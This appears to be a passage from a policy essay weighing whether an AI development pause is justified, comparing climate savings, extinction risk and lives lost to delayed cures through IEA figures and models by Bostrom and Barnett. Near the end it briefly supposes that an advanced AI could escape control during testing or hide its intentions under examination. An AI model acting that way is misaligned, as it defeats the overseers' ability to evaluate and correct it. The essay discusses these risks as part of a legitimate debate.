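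Technology and politics are also harder to separate than Dotson suggests. Renewable energy spread as it became cheaper, and it became cheaper partly because engineers improved it. Governments that now refuse to pay extra for clean steel or cement would support it if it were cheap to make. Two of Dotson's examples of what commitment can achieve, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, were enormous research efforts that could not have succeeded with the technology available when they began.

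### What could AI save?

The figure that supporters of AI find most useful comes from the IEA's 2025 analysis, which found that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about four times what data centres would emit that year in the IEA's main projection. The IEA estimates that the cut would equal around 5% of energy-related emissions (quoted in Axios, 2025, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*).

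The savings come from many small improvements. Software can spot methane leaks in satellite data, so oil and gas companies can repair them sooner. Better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of the energy used in a building that has a management system, and better routes and driving save 5 to 10% in transport.

The estimate depends on wide adoption, but the IEA sees no momentum towards that and says the effect could be marginal without it. Companies lack data, digital equipment and skilled staff. Some savings could also disappear if, for example, self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains and buses. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, and that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% that year. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but the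 extra demand could plausibly cancel the saving.

Environmental groups are more critical of the industry's claims. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) found that most of the promised benefits come from "traditional" AI, which uses much less energy than chatbots, and that the evidence even for those benefits tends to be weak. According to Greenpeace, the report classed 74% of the claims as unproven and found no case in which a consumer chatbot had delivered substantial, verifiable emissions cuts. Both groups campaign against data centre expansion, but Ostrovsky also expects many of the savings to come from traditional machine learning.

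The IEA's estimate helps PauseAI's case more than PauseAI's own environmental page does. The IEA counted only existing applications and left out any breakthroughs, so none of the 1,400 million tonnes depends on a future frontier model. Leak detectors and heating controls are narrow AI, so PauseAI's exemption would keep them legal. The exemption therefore works better for the climate than for medicine, where the largest hoped-for benefits depend on general agents.

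A pause would instead put at risk the breakthroughs that the IEA left out, such as working fusion or much better batteries. Ostrovsky thinks frontier language models show promise in scientific discovery, but the IEA doesn't estimate how much they might help the climate, and any estimate would be a guess. However, if a pause saves at most 0.3% of emissions by holding back data centres, frontier AI would need to cut emissions by only slightly more than that for the pause to raise them overall. A pause could also avoid some of the energy demand from faster economic growth, which would raise that threshold to a few per cent. But people would be poorer as a result, so PauseAI could hardly claim this as a benefit in an argument about lives.

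The effect on the climate also depends on how long the pause lasts. Data centres emit carbon dioxide from the day they open, while a new kind of reactor or battery needs years of testing and construction before it replaces any coal. A pause of two or three years would probably help the climate very slightly. One that lasted decades could do real damage if AI turned out to be good at inventing clean technology.

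### Does climate belong in this argument?

PauseAI has an understandable reason to talk about energy, since environmental concerns bring in people who might never come to a protest about superintelligence. At a London march that PauseAI helped to organise in February 2026, participants often brought up data centres and water while the group's leaders spoke about existential risk, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

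AI's energy use is a poor answer to the claim that a pause would lead to deaths. The emissions a pause could prevent are tiny by global standards, and PauseAI exaggerates them at least tenfold. A critic who notices the mistake may also doubt what PauseAI says about extinction. PauseAI would do better to point out that the climate benefits estimated so far come from AI it doesn't want to stop. Its critics have a much stronger case on disease than on climate.

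## Does the risk of extinction outweigh the lives lost to delay?

A pause that delayed cures could still save lives overall if it made human extinction less likely. PauseAI's other replies can reduce the loss of life from delay but not eliminate it, so its case depends mainly on extinction risk.

### PauseAI's case

PauseAI uses the 14% average among AI researchers in its aeroplane comparison. It also gives a 30% average for safety researchers, whose individual answers range from 2% to 97%. It admits that both groups may be biased, because people who fear a disaster are more likely to go into safety research and people who expect AI to be beneficial are more likely to build it. PauseAI doesn't date these surveys, but it treats April 2023 as recent on the same page, so they are probably from 2023 or earlier.

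Joep Meindertsma also argued that people can undo a pause, in an April 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that AI companies would complain about having no clear criterion for when they could resume. Meindertsma admitted that the proposal was vague, but said that democratic societies could "press play again" whenever they decided to, whereas nobody could reverse the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

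His second argument was that the risk was already high enough. He thought the next training run had a more than 1% chance of creating a dangerous AI, and that such a system could do harm even if its makers never released it, for example if hackers stole it.

Companies have since trained many larger models without the disaster he feared. That is weak evidence against his estimate, since thirty runs with a 1% risk each have about a 74% chance of all being safe. The bigger problem is that a pause only postpones the risky run. If researchers learn nothing in the meantime, the same risk will remain when training resumes.

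The argument about reversibility is also incomplete, because governments can end a pause but can't bring back patients who died during it. Extinction is still far worse, because it kills everyone and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. That difference justifies accepting some delay, but it doesn't establish how much.

AI's benefits are indeed worth nothing if humanity dies out, but a patient who dies in the third year of a pause won't benefit from safe AI that arrives in the tenth. Whether a pause is worth such deaths depends on how much it would lower the risk of extinction.

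### How much safer would a pause have to make AI?

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in extinction risk at which a pause saves as many lives, in expectation, as its delay costs:

break-even risk reduction = (deaths AI would avert per year × years of delay) ÷ people alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 62 million die each year, slightly more than the 55 million estimate mentioned earlier. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 62 million people would die because of a ten-year pause, or 0.76% of everyone alive. The pause would then have to lower extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. If AI would prevent every death, the pause would have to lower the risk by 7.6 points.

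| Length of pause | AI would avert 10% of deaths | AI would avert 50% | AI would avert all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 years | 0.8 points | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 30 years | 2.3 points | 11 points | 23 points |

If the risk is 14%, lowering it by 0.76 points would remove about a twentieth of it, which a decade of safety research could plausibly do. Lowering it by 7.6 points would remove more than half. The median researcher in PauseAI's survey put the risk at 5%, in which case even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would lower it by only 5 points. Someone who accepts that median and expects AI to cure nearly everything would need a reason beyond saving people now alive to support a ten-year pause.

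In a similar calculation, Barnett supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction, saving 1% of humanity in expectation. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million lives would be lost to the delay, or about 8.3% of the people alive. One supporter of more caution conceded in reply that, if future generations count for nothing, a pause is a bad deal unless it lowers the risk by about one percentage point a year. He expected a pause to do notably better than that. Both estimates of how much a pause would lower the risk are guesses, and PauseAI hasn't offered its own.

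The formula counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill children. If cures gave patients ten more years on average, and extinction took 40 years from each person, the 7.6 points would fall to 1.9. But if AI could make old people young again, a patient who missed the cure would lose as much as anyone else, and the figure would go back up.

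Nobody knows when the cures would arrive, either. The later they come, the fewer people alive today would live to benefit from them, with or without a pause. The formula also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

### Do future generations settle it?

Counting future generations can make the harm from delay look tiny. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034, and a 70% chance if people hold it back until 2100. A good outcome might let so many people live so well, for so long, that 66 years of avoidable disease and death would subtract only about 1% from its value. If the full value is 100, waiting has an expected value of about 69 and rushing has 50, so the pause is much better even though billions of people die during it.

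This is the reasoning that Barnett rejects. If more than 10^23 potential people count, he argues, everyone now alive becomes a rounding error, and he would refuse to accept that even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. In the 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett traces the reasoning to Nick Bostrom, who concluded two decades earlier that a delay of over ten million years could be worth a one-point reduction in existential risk. Barnett says this depends on four assumptions:

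1. Settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
2. It would not be bad if everyone alive died painlessly and other people took their place.
3. A long delay would not change how valuable the eventual civilisation is.
4. Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits today.

The third looks especially weak. If human values are so fragile that a small error in training an AI could ruin the future, a million years of cultural change could presumably ruin it too.

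Barnett also thinks the case for delay is less utilitarian than its supporters believe. Utilitarians traditionally value well-being or preferences in any species, so if AIs that replaced humanity had rich preferences, a utilitarian couldn't value their future at zero. People who care specifically about humans could do so, but Barnett asks why they would then care more about the species than about the humans dying now.

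Barnett's critics answer that nobody knows whether AIs will have preferences that matter morally. They also say that a person can want humanity to survive without being a utilitarian. This second reply seems right, and PauseAI's FAQ doesn't appeal to utilitarianism. Barnett's objection therefore weakens the calculation based on the vast future more than it weakens the ordinary view that human extinction would be terrible. But people who hold the ordinary view still have to take the lives lost to delay into account.

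### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only people alive today count. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery rather than to a risky game or flight. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without the operation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without it, but about 1,400 if they survive the launch and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, still more than double PauseAI's 14%.

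Bostrom also models a delayed launch, since few people want to choose between launching now and never launching. In his model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once even when the risk is 50%, because waiting reduces it so little.

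These short waits depend heavily on the model's death rate. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left on average, but the real figure is about 0.76%. Most people alive today are fairly young, and few of them will die in the next decade.

At an extinction risk of 20%, a year of safety work lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, but the launch would have killed a fifth of them anyway. The deaths due to waiting therefore come to about two points as well, so there is little reason to wait. At the real death rate, they come to only 0.6 points. Using the real rate in the model, with nothing else changed, raises the best wait from eight months to about ten years.

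Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly to AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help with the research. In his examples, he also assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that.

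PauseAI wants to pause much earlier than Bostrom proposes. Meindertsma argues that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that the system could escape control before its makers finish testing it. Bostrom's late pause works only if researchers can study such a system safely. An early pause avoids that danger but leaves researchers with only weaker models to study.

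Bostrom also points out that the old and the sick gain most from developing AI quickly. A 25-year-old American man has only about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, so he has less to lose by waiting.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected to the paper's whole approach. Jan Kulveit wrote that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader said that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

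Bostrom answered that this perspective may belong in a broader ethical view, but that he doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also argued that it describes real politics better than concern for all possible future people does, since governments spend much more on current citizens than on long-term problems like nuclear waste. In the paper, he warns that the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

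The most useful reply came from a reader who reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to justify a pause of about a decade, without relying on the enormous numbers that Barnett objects to.

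In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This supports PauseAI's complaint that AI companies are putting everyone at risk without their consent. But a pause would also be imposed on people who might not want it, including patients with no other hope. Those patients would still die if they were outvoted, although a majority vote would be a fair way to decide.

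### Is preventing a cure the same as harming the patient?

Barnett says that anyone who stops a cancer cure from being developed harms him if he then dies of cancer. He compares a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. One critic replied that a pause is more like forcing a scientist to retire. In the critic's view, this harms the scientist, but the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have saved have no claim to those discoveries.

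Barnett is right that a government uses force when it bans a training run, which is more than declining to fund research. But the surgeon in his analogy is operating on one patient with a known procedure. A closer comparison is an operation that might save the patient or kill everyone in the hospital, and few people would call it murder to stop that surgeon. Barnett accepts that his case for speeding up AI depends in large part on the risk being low. Calling the lost cure a harm therefore doesn't settle the argument, which also depends on the size of the risk.

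### What if the pause never ends?

The number of lives lost to a pause grows with every year, but a pause can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose AI would avert all deaths and a pause would remove all the risk. Counting only people now alive, a 14% risk would justify a pause of at most about 18 years. Barnett puts his own chance of being killed by AI in the next 20 years at roughly 4%, which would justify at most about five years. One of Bostrom's readers puts the risk of ruin far above 50%, which would justify more than 65. If AI would avert only a tenth of deaths, all these limits would be ten times longer, and most people alive today would die before a pause reached them.

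PauseAI sets no end date for the pause and accepts that alignment may be unsolvable. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he wasn't convinced anyone could build a provably safe AI, and that he didn't know exactly how to define one.

If alignment is impossible, a permanent pause would prevent very few cures, because the AI expected to develop them would have killed the people who needed them. A pause would do more harm if a system would have been safe but nobody could prove it, since people could go on dying for decades from diseases it could have cured. PauseAI's demand for proof makes this outcome more likely than a looser standard would.

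Barnett doubts that companies could prove an advanced AI system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because the main worry is that such a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

Past moratoriums have not always ended as planned. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Meindertsma is right that governments *can* end a pause, but they may not want to, especially if chips have improved so much in the meantime that lifting the pause would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

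A long pause would also get harder to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Eventually a small group could train a dangerous model cheaply, and he thinks only a global police state could stop every such group for more than a few decades. One critic replied that countries would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting a police state. That suggests a pause is unlikely to lead to tyranny or last for centuries. But if countries gave it up before AI was safe, the delay would have harmed patients and might have added little safety.

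The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that also supports slowing down, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, while companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

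The plan would delay superintelligence by roughly a decade, so to break even it would need to cut extinction risk by at most about 7.6 percentage points. The figure is probably much lower, because AI would keep improving and people would keep using it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI that capable could do a lot of medical research before 2040. PauseAI's ban on more powerful general systems would also hold back much of that research.

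A fixed date also has a drawback, because researchers might not have solved alignment by 2040. Governments would then have to either launch a system they didn't trust or extend the delay, which would restart the argument about patients who might die waiting.
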